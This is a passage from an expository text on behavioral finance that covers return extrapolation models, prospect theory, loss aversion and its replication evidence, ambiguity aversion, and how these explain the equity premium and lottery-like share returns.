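Surveys of investors suggest a $\theta$ of about 0.9 per quarter, which means that the last two years of returns matter most. Stefano Cassella and Huseyin Gulen found that $\theta$ changes over time and used this variation to test the theory. When $\theta$ is low, investors soon forget the gains that excited them, so an overpriced market should fall sooner. As predicted, when $\theta$ was low, high prices relative to dividends preceded especially low returns over the next year.

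In the simple model, extrapolators steadily buy during a bubble and fundamental traders steadily sell, but real investors often move in and out of the market. Barberis, Greenwood, Lawrence Jin and Shleifer therefore proposed a model in 2018 in which each extrapolator also worries that the price may be too high, and the balance between excitement and worry shifts slightly from day to day. Both feelings are strong in a bubble, so a small shift makes an investor buy or sell a lot. This implies that trading volume should be highest after large price rises, and the researchers found this pattern in four historical bubbles.

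### Rational traders who do not correct the price

The fundamental traders in these models are fairly naive, since they do not anticipate what extrapolators will do. *X-CAPM* (Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2013 working paper, published in a journal in 2015), short for "extrapolative capital asset pricing model", tests whether traders who do anticipate it would remove the error. It combines extrapolators with fully rational traders. Both groups live forever and choose how much to consume and invest to maximise expected utility. They differ only in their forecasts of prices.

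When good news raises the price, extrapolators push it too high. Rational traders know this, but they also know that the recent rise will keep extrapolators optimistic for some time. They therefore expect returns in the near future to be only slightly lower than usual, and sell only a little. If half of investors are extrapolators and extrapolate as survey respondents do, the standard deviation of annual price changes is 30% higher than in a market of only rational traders. Rational traders may even add to the overpricing. In a 1990 model by Bradford De Long and others, they buy early in a bubble in order to sell to extrapolators later. Hedge funds did hold unusually large amounts of technology shares in the late 1990s.

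The X-CAPM does not explain everything the simpler model does. Its extrapolators respond to the latest price change immediately, so it produces no short-run momentum. It also cannot produce a large equity premium without very high risk aversion. Its advantage is that its investors expect high returns after prices have risen, as survey respondents do. In the 1998 earnings model, investors expect higher earnings after good news, but the price already reflects those expected earnings, so the return they expect never changes.

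### Experience effects and extrapolation with limits

The extrapolators described so far all look back over the same history. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel proposed in 2011 that each person relies on the returns of their own lifetime. For someone of a given age, the return from $k$ years ago gets a weight proportional to $(\text{age}-k)^{\lambda}$, and returns from before their birth get none. Malmendier and Nagel estimated $\lambda$ at about 1.5 from American households' investments. With that value, the last three years make up about 24% of the total weight for a 30-year-old and 10% for a 70-year-old. The young should therefore move into shares more than the old do after a few good years.

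This helps explain who buys and sells, because a run of good or bad news makes generations disagree and trade with each other. But the estimated $\lambda$ of 1.5 is hard to reconcile with the surveys. It gives substantial weight to returns from decades ago, whereas survey answers depend mostly on the last two years. Investors may use both long and short memories, or they may form their survey answers differently from their investment decisions.

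A recent extension changes how strongly investors react, instead of how far back they look. In the usual formula, a return twice as large has twice the effect on beliefs. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Nonlinear Return Extrapolation and Optimal Portfolio Choice under Stochastic Volatility*, replace it with a curve that flattens out for extreme returns and is steeper for losses. If $X$ is the weighted average of past returns, the error in the investor's expected return is proportional to

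$$f(X)=\tanh(\lambda X)+\beta\tanh(\lambda X)\,[1-\tanh(\lambda X)].$$

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, $\lambda$ here determines how quickly the curve flattens, and $\beta$ determines the asymmetry. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the error cannot exceed 1 after gains or 2 after losses. Yan and colleagues find that this investor loses less welfare than one who extrapolates linearly with the same sensitivity to small returns. This is not very surprising, since a limit on the error matters most in extreme markets, where linear extrapolation is most harmful.

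The model takes the share price as given, so it does not show whether limited extrapolation would make bubbles smaller. Yan and colleagues justify the asymmetry by loss aversion, which is normally a feature of preferences, but they put it into the investor's beliefs. As a result, the investor sells more after a loss than they buy after an equal gain, even though their utility has no reference point separating losses from gains.

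### How large the errors must be

A model can reproduce the direction of an anomaly but require implausibly large errors by investors to reproduce its size. In *Biased Beliefs, Asset Prices, and Investment*, Altı and Tetlock therefore estimated how large the errors would have to be. In their model, investors estimate each firm's productivity from its profits and from a "soft" signal, which stands for everything else they know about the firm. Investors may overestimate the precision of the soft signal (overconfidence) or how long high productivity lasts (overextrapolation). They apply Bayes' rule using these possibly false values. Managers share the investors' beliefs and invest to maximise the current share price.

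Overconfidence and overextrapolation are hard to separate because both make investors overvalue firms with high prices and heavy investment, but their effects on profitable firms distinguish them. Overconfident investors give too little attention to profits, so profitable firms are underpriced and have high returns later. Overextrapolating investors expect profits to last longer than they do, which makes profitable firms overpriced and their later returns low. In the data, profitable firms have somewhat higher returns than others, though the effect is smaller than overconfidence alone would produce.

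Altı and Tetlock chose the parameters that best matched 15 facts about American firms, including their investment, profits and returns. The soft signal had a precision of 0.496, on a scale from 0 for a useless signal to 1 for a perfect one, but investors behaved as if it were 0.852. Productivity returned towards its average at a rate of 0.158 a year, and investors acted as if the rate were 0.112. At these rates, half of a firm's advantage disappears in about 4.4 years, but investors think it takes 6.2.

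When these investors are 80% sure that productivity lies within a certain range, they are right only 22% of the time. This overconfidence is about a third larger than in surveys of business students, money managers and executives, who are also badly overconfident. The investors' overextrapolation is only about half of what Altı and Tetlock found in stock analysts' earnings forecasts. So the errors needed to explain the anomalies are not absurd, though the overconfidence is somewhat larger than surveys find.

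The data rejected versions of the model with only overconfidence, only overextrapolation, or neither. Overconfidence mattered more. Adding overextrapolation hardly improved the fit when investors were otherwise rational, but improved it a great deal when they were overconfident. The estimate of overextrapolation is imprecise, with a standard error as large as the estimate itself.

The estimates also depend on the assumption that there is only one kind of investor. If rational traders own part of the market and pull prices towards the correct level, the remaining investors must make larger errors to produce the same anomalies. In the model, expensive shares are riskier than cheap ones, which makes the high returns on cheap shares harder to explain and also increases the error needed to produce them. Altı and Tetlock acknowledge that other measures of risk could lead to different conclusions.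 If cheap shares carry a risk that the model omits, some of the return it attributes to error is a fair reward for bearing that risk.

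## How choices depart from expected utility

The loss-averse investor in the first section had the right belief about the share and still chose against expected utility. Such departures are easiest to see in problems that state the probabilities, because the person has no beliefs to update. In these problems, SEU reduces to the older theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which weights the utility of each outcome by its stated probability.

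The central axiom of that theory is independence. If someone prefers lottery $P$ to lottery $Q$, the preference must survive when both are mixed with the same third lottery $R$ in the same proportion:

$$P\succ Q\;\Rightarrow\;\alpha P+(1-\alpha)R\;\succ\;\alpha Q+(1-\alpha)R$$

Paul Samuelson thought this arbitrary until Savage persuaded him otherwise in a letter (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024, *Bounded Rationality, Beliefs, and Behavior*). Savage imagined two contracts that pay the same if event $F$ occurs and differ only if event $E$ occurs. A sensible person therefore ignores $F$ and takes the contract that pays better under $E$. Savage called this the sure-thing principle and made it the key axiom of SEU.

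### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which most people violate independence. Kahneman and Tversky used a version of them in 1979. When they offered people a certain 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% chose the certain 3,000. When they divided both chances by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000.

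If the utility of winning nothing is zero, choosing the certain 3,000 implies $u(3000)>0.8\,u(4000)$. Choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 implies $0.2\,u(4000)>0.25\,u(3000)$, and multiplying by four gives $0.8\,u(4000)>u(3000)$, which contradicts the first inequality. No utility function fits both choices, however averse to risk the person is. Different people answered the two problems, but if everyone had obeyed the axiom, about the same share would have chosen 3,000 in each.

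Kahneman and Tversky also described the smaller chances as a game with two stages. The game has a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Otherwise, the player gets either an 80% chance of 4,000 or a certain 3,000, but must choose between them before the game starts. The overall chances are again 20% for the 4,000 and 25% for the 3,000, yet 78% of people chose the 3,000. They were breaking a different axiom, reduction, under which a lottery in stages is equal to a single lottery with the same overall odds. Schweighofer-Kodritsch suggests that people violate independence because they do not notice what two lotteries have in common, and that the two-stage description makes the common part obvious.

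Professional investors do the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones average:

| | Change below 30 | 30 to 35 | Above 35 | Share choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| Risky bet | $25,000 | 0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Safe bet, first column removed | 0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
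| Risky bet, first column removed | 0 | 0 | $75,000 | 77% |

In each choice, the safe and risky bets pay the same if the change is below 30, so by the sure-thing principle the amount in that column should not affect which bet a manager prefers. But 53% of the managers chose the safe bet when the column paid $25,000 and the risky bet when it paid nothing. The managers were given no probabilities, but this pair of choices is inconsistent with expected utility whatever they believed about the Dow.

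### The same money, described as a gain or a loss

In another of their 1979 experiments, which did not test the independence axiom, Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine that they had received 1,000 and could choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. They told another group to imagine that they had received 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In the first group 84% took the certain 500, while in the second 69% took the gamble.

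Both groups faced the same choice, between ending up with 1,500 for certain and having an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Their answers violate description invariance, the assumption in expected utility theory that two descriptions of one choice lead to the same preference. People treated the money they had already received as a reference point and counted gains and losses from there.

### Prospect theory

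Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory to account for choices like these. In the 1992 version, a person values each gain or loss $x$ with a function $v$ and weights its probability with a function $w$:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & x<0\end{cases}\qquad\qquad w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The parameter $\gamma$ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each received a flat fee of $25 for spending three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts.

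The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra dollar matter a little less the further it is from the reference point, so people are cautious about gains but willing to take risks to avoid losses. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. The probability weighting function $w$ is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, so people respond strongly to the difference between impossible and unlikely, or between likely and certain, but weakly to the difference between 30% and 40%.

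Take a 5% chance of $100. The formula gives the 5% a weight of 0.13. The gamble is then worth as much as a sure amount $c$ for which $c^{0.88}=0.13\times 100^{0.88}$, or about $10, twice its expected value of $5. Repeating the calculation for three similar gambles gives the following:

| Gamble | Expected value | Value by the formula | Students' median value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 |
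| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 |

The same person therefore overpays for lottery tickets and for insurance, is too cautious about likely gains, and gambles to escape a likely loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. The formula is least accurate for the lottery ticket, which the students liked even more than it predicts.

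Probability weighting also explains the Allais choices. Cutting a chance from 100% to 80% reduces its weight from 1 to 0.61, while cutting it from 25% to 20% reduces the weight only from 0.29 to 0.26. The larger prize of 4,000 makes up for the small reduction but not for the large one.

The evidence for a reference point comes from raising or lowering every outcome of a gamble by the same amount. Students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger amount. To accept a possible loss that was $30 bigger, they wanted a possible gain that was $62 bigger. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every outcome, so that no outcome was a loss, students wanted only $29 more in the larger prize to accept $30 less in the smaller one.

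With more than two outcomes, weighting each probability separately leads to absurd results. A gamble with twenty equally likely prizes, all between $99 and $100, would get twenty weights of 0.13, which add up to 2.6, so a person would pay far more than $100 for it. The 1992 version avoids this by ranking the outcomes. The weight on a gain is the weight of doing at least that well minus the weight of doing strictly better:

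$$\pi_i=w(p_i+\dots+p_n)-w(p_{i+1}+\dots+p_n)$$

Here $n$ labels the best outcome. Losses are weighted in the same way, starting from the worst. The weights on a gamble with only gains now add up to 1, and nobody who follows the formula will choose an option that is worse in every respect.

So an agent in prospect theory still maximises $\sum_i\pi_i v(x_i)$, and may be perfectly predictable and know all the odds. In the first section's example, an investor who correctly believes that a firm is good with probability 0.7 gives the 0.7 chance of gaining 20 a weight of 0.53 and the 0.3 chance of losing 24 a weight of 0.33. The total value is −4.6, so the investor refuses the share. The 0.53 is a weight, and this investor would report a belief of 0.7 if asked, although the weight could be mistaken for the belief of someone who hardly reacted to the good news.

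### Small bets and narrow framing

Many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. In 2000 Matthew Rabin proved that explaining this refusal by ordinary risk aversion, as economists used to, has absurd consequences.

Write $u'$ for the value of one more dollar. Refusing the bet at wealth $W$ means that the $100 loss matters more than the $110 gain. Since each dollar is worth no more than the one before it,

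$$110\,u'(W+110)\;\le\;u(W+110)-u(W)\;\le\;u(W)-u(W-100)\;\le\;100\,u'(W-100).$$

The value of a dollar therefore falls by at least one eleventh whenever wealth rises by $210. That is an enormous rate. If the person would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, and a dollar is worth $m$ to them today, then even an infinite prize is worth at most

$$210\,m\left(1+\tfrac{10}{11}+\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2+\dots\right)=2{,}310\,m.$$

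As wealth falls, dollars become more valuable at the same rate, so a loss of $1,680 lowers utility by at least 2,400$m$. This person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any sum, however large. Rabin's sharper calculation lowers the $1,680 to $1,000. The assumption that people would refuse the small bet at any level of wealth is strong, but Rabin found nearly as extreme results when they refuse it only over a limited range of wealth.

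Loss aversion has no such consequences, because the reference point changes with the person's wealth. Without the slight curvature and the probability weights, the small bet is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −57.5, so the person refuses it. An even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $3,000 is worth 375, so the same person accepts it.

But loss aversion alone doesn't explain why people refuse the small bet. Most people already face other risks, and combining the bet with those can make it worth taking. Imagine someone who already has an even chance of gaining or losing $1,000 on their savings, which they value at −625. If they add the small bet, the four equally likely results are gains of $1,110 and $900 and losses of $890 and $1,100. They value this combination at about −617, which is higher, so they should accept the bet. To refuse, they must judge the bet in isolation, which economists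 call narrow framing. Barberis, Ming Huang and Thaler made this argument in 2006.

Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that narrow framing can lead people to choose a worse gamble. They asked people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of people chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. This second combination is $10 better whatever happens, but a person sees this only after adding the two choices together.

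### Unknown odds

In prospect theory, people know the odds but give outcomes weights that differ from those odds. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices that do not fit any odds. One urn holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and another holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportions. A person names a colour, draws a ball and wins a prize if the colour matches. Many people prefer to draw from the urn with known proportions, whichever colour they are betting on. If they think a ball from the unknown urn is red with probability $p$, preferring the known urn for a bet on red means that $p$ is below 0.5. Preferring it for a bet on green means that $1-p$ is also below 0.5, so no value of $p$ fits both preferences.

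Ellsberg's other urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People tend to bet on red rather than black. If yellow also wins, they switch and bet on black or yellow rather than red or yellow. A yellow ball pays the same under either bet in each pair, so the switch violates the sure-thing principle.

This preference for known odds is ambiguity aversion. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known model of it, the maxmin rule, in 1989. The agent has a set $C$ of probabilities instead of a single one, and judges each act by whichever member of the set makes it look worst:

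$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

In the urn with three colours, the probability of red is 1/3 and the probability of black may be anything from 0 to 2/3. If the prize is 100 and we ignore risk aversion, a bet on red is worth 33 and a bet on black is worth 0. A bet on red or yellow is worth 33, since there may be no yellow balls, while a bet on black or yellow is worth 67. These values match the choices Ellsberg described.

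The maxmin rule can keep an investor out of a market altogether. In the first section's example, an SEU investor will buy at least a little of the share if the probability that the firm is good exceeds 0.545, and will sell it short if the probability is lower. A maxmin investor who thinks the probability lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8 will do neither. This investor judges a purchase as if the probability were 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 2, and a short sale as if it were 0.8, which gives an expected loss of 11.2.

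Ambiguity aversion is hard to classify as either a mistaken belief or an unusual preference. Barberis treats it as a preference, and choosing by the worst case certainly departs from expected utility. But Bayes' rule starts from a single prior, and an ambiguity-averse investor has a set of them. The investor can update every prior in the set correctly and still have no single belief to compare with the correct one.

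The maxmin rule also does not fully explain how people choose when the odds are unknown. Chip Heath and Tversky found in 1991 that people often prefer to bet on a subject they know well, where the probability is vague, rather than on an equally likely chance event with a clear probability. A person who only disliked vagueness would choose the chance event.

### How well the findings have held up

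The 1979 experiments had between 64 and 141 participants per problem, and the money was imaginary. In 2019, researchers put 17 of the problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, again with imaginary money, in amounts adjusted to local incomes. By their main count, the results matched the originals for 16 of the 17 problems. The Allais pattern appeared in every country, and so did the different reactions to receiving 1,000 or 2,000 first, but 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The least reliable finding was that people reverse their attitude to risk when gains become losses, which appeared in only 16% of the countries for one pair of problems.

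Probability weighting is also well supported, though its size is uncertain. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers covering about 52,000 people. The average was 0.68 on a scale where 1 means that people respond fully to differences in probability, and they estimated a 99.2% chance that a new study would find a value below 1. But estimates varied widely, and the best predictor was how the question was asked. People seemed less sensitive to probabilities when they worked through a list of sure amounts, as the students did in 1992, than when they made single choices between two gambles. A stable taste for risk should not depend on how the questions are laid out, so some of the weighting may come from difficulty in processing probabilities.

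Researchers disagree most about loss aversion. The figure of 2.25 became standard in financial models although it came from 25 students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955 (95% interval 1.82 to 2.10). The distribution has a long upper tail, and the median in the 2021 draft by Brown and colleagues was only 1.69. The draft also cites a smaller analysis by Lukasz Walasek and colleagues, which refitted one model to the raw data of 17 articles and found 1.31. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports a similar range, 1.25 to 1.45, after allowing for the curvature of $v$ and for probability weighting, both of which can be mistaken for loss aversion.

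These differences can change whether an investor buys the share in the first section's example. If we count only loss aversion, the share is worth 14 − 7.2$\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on losses. An investor with the standard $\lambda$ of 2.25 refuses it, one with the mean of 1.955 is almost indifferent, and one with 1.69 buys it.

Collins, in *The case against loss aversion*, quotes a review concluding that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, argue that the design of earlier experiments with small sums produced the result, for example by offering gains and losses of different sizes or by listing the losses in increasing order. They reproduced loss aversion with the original design, but report that it disappeared for small losses when they removed these features. The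 experiments on stake size contradict this finding, because loss aversion in them was only slightly weaker for small sums.

A more serious challenge is that many people may not be loss averse. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) measured loss aversion in three representative surveys of 3,000 Americans in all, with real money at stake. About half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value. Experts had predicted that 70 to 90% would be loss averse, as in earlier studies, most of which used students or laboratory volunteers. Average loss aversion can therefore be high even when many people are loss tolerant.

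Experience does not seem to remove loss aversion. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026) reports interviews with business owners and managers in a competitive industry. Of these, 74% gave losses more weight than gains, and 30% gave them more than three times the weight. Those with more market experience were more loss averse. However, Chapman and colleagues found that loss-tolerant people kept a larger part of their assets in shares, so the people who own most of the stock market may be less loss averse than the population as a whole.

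## Market models in which investors choose against expected utility

The investors in these models have correct beliefs about the average return on shares, how much returns vary and how often a speculative share pays off. Prices still differ from those in the rational model because these investors care about gains and losses, give extra weight to rare outcomes or avoid unknown odds. Barberis considers the approach most useful for explaining average returns, including the high return on the stock market as a whole and the low return on shares that resemble lottery tickets.

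### Frequent checking and the equity premium

In 1963 Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but was willing to accept a hundred such bets. He said he refused the single bet because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain. Samuelson proved that these choices were inconsistent with expected utility if the colleague would also refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series.

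Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, showed that loss aversion can explain both answers. If the colleague weights losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains, one bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25 to him. Two bets together give a 25% chance of winning 400, a 50% chance of winning 100 and a 25% chance of losing 200. They are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so he should accept them if he looks only at the total. If he counts each result as it arrives, they are worth −50, so he should refuse them.

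Owning shares is like accepting a long series of favourable bets, so its appeal also depends on how often the owner looks. Suppose shares return $\mu$ a year more than a safe asset on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each year's return is independent of the others. Ignoring compounding, the extra return over $T$ years has an average of $\mu T$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. The average grows faster than the standard deviation, so losses matter less over longer periods. If returns follow a normal distribution and the investor counts losses $\lambda$ times, shares are exactly as attractive as the safe asset when

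$$\mu=\frac{c\,\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},\qquad\text{where}\quad c=(\lambda-1)\left[\phi(c)-c\,\Phi(-c)\right].$$

Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and the term in square brackets measures the average loss. With $\lambda$ at 2.25, $c$ is 0.323. If $\sigma$ is 20%, an investor who checks once a year requires a premium of 6.5%, and one who checks every month requires 22%.

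Benartzi and Thaler drew samples from American monthly returns between 1926 and 1990 rather than assuming that returns were normally distributed. They drew 10,000 samples for each evaluation period, the time over which an investor adds up gains and losses, and valued the results with the full 1992 version of prospect theory. Shares became as attractive as bonds or treasury bills at an evaluation period of between 9 and 12 months. In the comparison they trusted most, between shares and five-year bonds before inflation, the period was 11 to 12 months. The published version, Benartzi and Thaler (1995), also concludes that annual evaluation fits the equity premium. A year is plausible, since people file taxes and receive their fullest investment reports annually.

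They also calculated how the required premium would change if investors looked less often. The simple formula gives almost the same answers:

| Evaluation period | Premium in the simulations of Benartzi and Thaler | Premium by the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 years | 4.65% | 4.6% |
| 5 years | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 years | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The evaluation period differs from the time until the investor needs the money. Someone who is saving for retirement in thirty years but suffers over every annual statement will invest like someone who plans to spend the money next year. Benartzi and Thaler call the difference between 6.5% and 1.4% "the price of excessive vigilance" for a person who plans to hold shares for twenty years.

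Loss aversion produces most of this result. When Benartzi and Thaler replaced the decision weights with actual probabilities, the break-even period fell only to 10 months, and when they also removed the curvature of the value function, it fell to 8. They also found that an investor who evaluates annually would put about half of their savings into shares, which was the most common choice in the main retirement plan for American university staff.

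The result is sensitive to the size of loss aversion, which is disputed. The simple formula gives a premium of 5.3% with the average estimate of 1.955 from the previous section, but only 2.2% with the lowest estimate there, 1.31.

### Loss aversion that changes with past results

Benartzi and Thaler took the history of returns as given, so they explained why investors might require a high premium but not why prices fluctuate so much. Barberis, Huang and Santos (2001), in *Prospect Theory and Asset Prices*, built a market in which loss-averse investors set the price. Each investor maximises

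$$E\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left[\rho^{t}\,\frac{C_t^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}+b_t\,\rho^{t+1}\,v(X_{t+1})\right].$$

The first term is ordinary utility from consumption $C_t$, with $\rho$ measuring patience and $\gamma$ risk aversion. In the second term, $X_{t+1}$ is the year's gain or loss on shares relative to the interest the same money would have earned, and $b_t$ sets how much the investor cares about this gain or loss.

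With constant loss aversion, this model fails to match the real market. The price is always the same multiple of dividends, so returns vary only as much as dividend growth does, with a standard deviation of 12% a year instead of the actual 20%. Because returns are less volatile, investors require a premium of at most 2.9%. Benartzi and Thaler had avoided the problem by using actual returns, which already included the excess volatility.

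Barberis and colleagues therefore made loss aversion depend on past results. They relied on a 1990 study by Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson, who found that people usually took more risk after winning earlier gambles and less after losing them. Suppose an investor normally counts losses twice. If shares worth 100 fall to 80, the loss hurts by 40. If the investor remembers the shares at 90, the first 10 of the fall only uses up an earlier gain and counts once, so the fall hurts by 10 + 20 = 30. An investor who remembers the shares at 110 has already lost money and counts further losses 2.3 times, so a fall from 100 to 90 hurts by 23 instead of 20.

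These changes make prices more volatile than dividends. When good news about dividends raises the price, investors have gains to cushion later losses, so they accept a lower expected return and bid the price up further. Bad news has the opposite effect. High prices are therefore followed by low returns, as in the data. The correlation between share returns and consumption growth is 0.15 in this model, close to the actual 0.1. The two should be closely correlated in the habit model described earlier, which works in a similar way, because risk aversion there changes with consumption.

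| | Equity premium | Standard deviation of returns | Average loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant loss aversion | 2.2% | 12.0% | 2.25 |
| Loss aversion rises moderately after losses | 2.6% | 20.9% | 2.25 |
| Loss aversion rises sharply after losses | 5.0% | 23.8% | 3.5 |
| American data, 1926–1995 | 6.0% | 20.0% | |

The model explains volatility more easily than the equity premium. It produces a 5% premium only if average loss aversion is 3.5, well above most experimental estimates. Its interest rate is also too high, at 3.8% compared with 0.6% in the data, and its price-dividend ratio varies only about a third as much as the real one.

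The model also needs several assumptions that are not part of prospect theory. Investors must get utility from changes in the value of their shares as well as from consumption, remember past prices, and become more loss averse after losing money. The model leaves out probability weighting and the curvature of the value function. That curvature would lead people who have lost money to gamble to recover it, which seems to contradict the model's assumption that they become more cautious. Alex Imas partly reconciled the two in a 2016 experiment. Participants who had to pay for their losses after each gamble took less risk afterwards than participants who settled everything at the end. This supports the model only partly, because many investors in a falling market have not sold, so their losses are only on paper.

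The investors in the model also know that returns will be low after prices have risen. Barberis and colleagues acknowledge that in some surveys investors expect high returns after prices have risen, as models of extrapolation assume.

### Shares that resemble lottery tickets

Probability weighting should make the stock market as a whole less attractive, because the market occasionally crashes and investors give extra weight to that possibility. Enrico De Giorgi and Shane Legg showed in 2012 that adding probability weighting to a model with loss aversion raises the equity premium further. But probability weighting makes a single share more attractive if the share offers a small chance of an enormous gain.

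*Stocks as Lotteries* (Barberis and Huang, 2007), a working paper published the following year, begins with a market in which all returns follow a normal distribution, so a portfolio's average return and standard deviation describe its returns completely. In this market, investors who follow prospect theory choose the same mix of risky shares as investors who maximise expected utility, and the Capital Asset Pricing Model can hold. Prospect theory investors give extra weight to extreme outcomes in both tails of the distribution, and loss aversion makes the bad tail matter more.

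They then added a small share whose returns are positively skewed because it pays 10 with probability 0.09 and otherwise nothing, independently of the rest of the market. With interest at 2%, its expected payment of 0.9 is worth 0.9/1.02 = 0.88 today. An investor with ordinary risk aversion would pay almost exactly that, since a small independent risk hardly affects a diversified portfolio. When investors follow prospect theory, the price is 0.925, so buyers lose 2.7% on average when they could earn 2% safely.

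Some investors accept the poor average return and the lack of diversification because a large enough holding gives their whole portfolio a chance of a jackpot. For every 100 they have in the rest of the market, they put 8.6 into the lottery-like share, which gives them a 9% chance of collecting 93. They give that chance a weight well above 9%, enough to make up for the drawbacks. A much smaller holding would still lower their expected return but would not offer a jackpot worth having. A much larger one would add risk in exchange for a bigger jackpot, but extra winnings matter less to them as the jackpot grows.

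Investors therefore want either none of the share or a large holding. At a price of 0.925 the two choices are equally good, so people with identical preferences hold different portfolios. At 0.88 everyone would want the large holding and there would not be enough shares. In this example the overpricing disappears once the probability of the jackpot exceeds about 0.105, because the share then adds too little skewness to justify a concentrated holding. Arbitrageurs could sell the share short, but they would lose heavily whenever it paid the jackpot.

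This theory can explain the low returns on newly listed shares, most of which perform unremarkably while a few become enormously valuable. More direct tests also support it. Brian Boyer and colleagues predicted the skewness of shares from their characteristics in 2010, and Jennifer Conrad and colleagues inferred it from option prices in 2013. Both found that shares with more positive skewness earned less. Catastrophe bonds, which offer steady payments with a small chance of a large loss, have the opposite profile and have earned high returns.

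Data on who owns these shares also fit. Todd Mitton and Keith Vorkink found in 2007 that individuals with less diversified portfolios held more positively skewed shares, but they could not tell why from their data. *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* (2023) measured the preference directly by asking several thousand people in a nationally representative American survey to value simple lotteries. Respondents' probability weighting helped explain which of them had undiversified portfolios and which invested in lottery-type shares. This evidence is stronger because the preference was measured separately from the investments it is meant to explain.

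### Overweighting a rare event and overestimating it

In Barberis and Huang's model, buyers of the lottery-like share know that it pays off 9% of the time, and they buy it because of how they choose between risks. Real buyers may instead be making a belief error, by overestimating how often such a share pays off.

Suppose a share pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so its expected payoff is 1. One investor knows the probability but gives the payment a decision weight of 0.03. Another believes the probability is 0.03 and follows expected utility. Ignoring the curvature of utility, both will pay 3. At that price, the first expects to lose two-thirds of the money on average but finds the small chance worth it, while the second expects to break even. If each bought a thousand such shares and only ten paid off, the second would be surprised, having expected thirty, but the first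 would not. The second should also stop buying at that price after learning the true odds, which the first already knows.

An investor can misjudge a probability and also depart from expected utility when acting on it. The 1992 weighting formula turns a probability of 0.01 into a weight of about 0.055. If the investor wrongly believes the probability is 0.03, the weight becomes about 0.10.

Psychology gives good reason to expect some overestimation. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can remember examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The press writes about new listings that made their owners rich, such as Google, and ignores the many mediocre ones. Company founders, who read about the same few successes, are also too optimistic about their own chances.

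Probability weighting increases the importance of rare outcomes whether or not there has been a recent example, whereas availability can make people underestimate rare outcomes they have not heard about lately. After many years without a crash, for example, investors may think a crash is less likely than it is and borrow too much to buy shares.

Barberis considers it an open question how much of the low return on lottery-like shares comes from preferences and how much from beliefs. He also notes that people overweight rare outcomes when an experimenter describes the odds to them, but not when they learn the odds by sampling outcomes themselves. This complicates the explanation based on preferences, because investors learn about shares in both ways and it is unclear which result applies to them.

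### Fourteen anomalies out of twenty-three

The models so far use only parts of prospect theory. In 2021 Barberis, Lawrence Jin and Baolian Wang combined all of them and compared the model's predictions with 23 well-known patterns in the average returns of American shares. Barberis reports that it helps explain 14 of them. In the model, investors think about gains and losses on each share separately, and its average return depends on three properties:

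$$\text{average return}=f\big(\underset{(+)}{\text{volatility}},\;\underset{(-)}{\text{skewness}},\;\underset{(+)}{\text{past gain of its holders}}\big)$$

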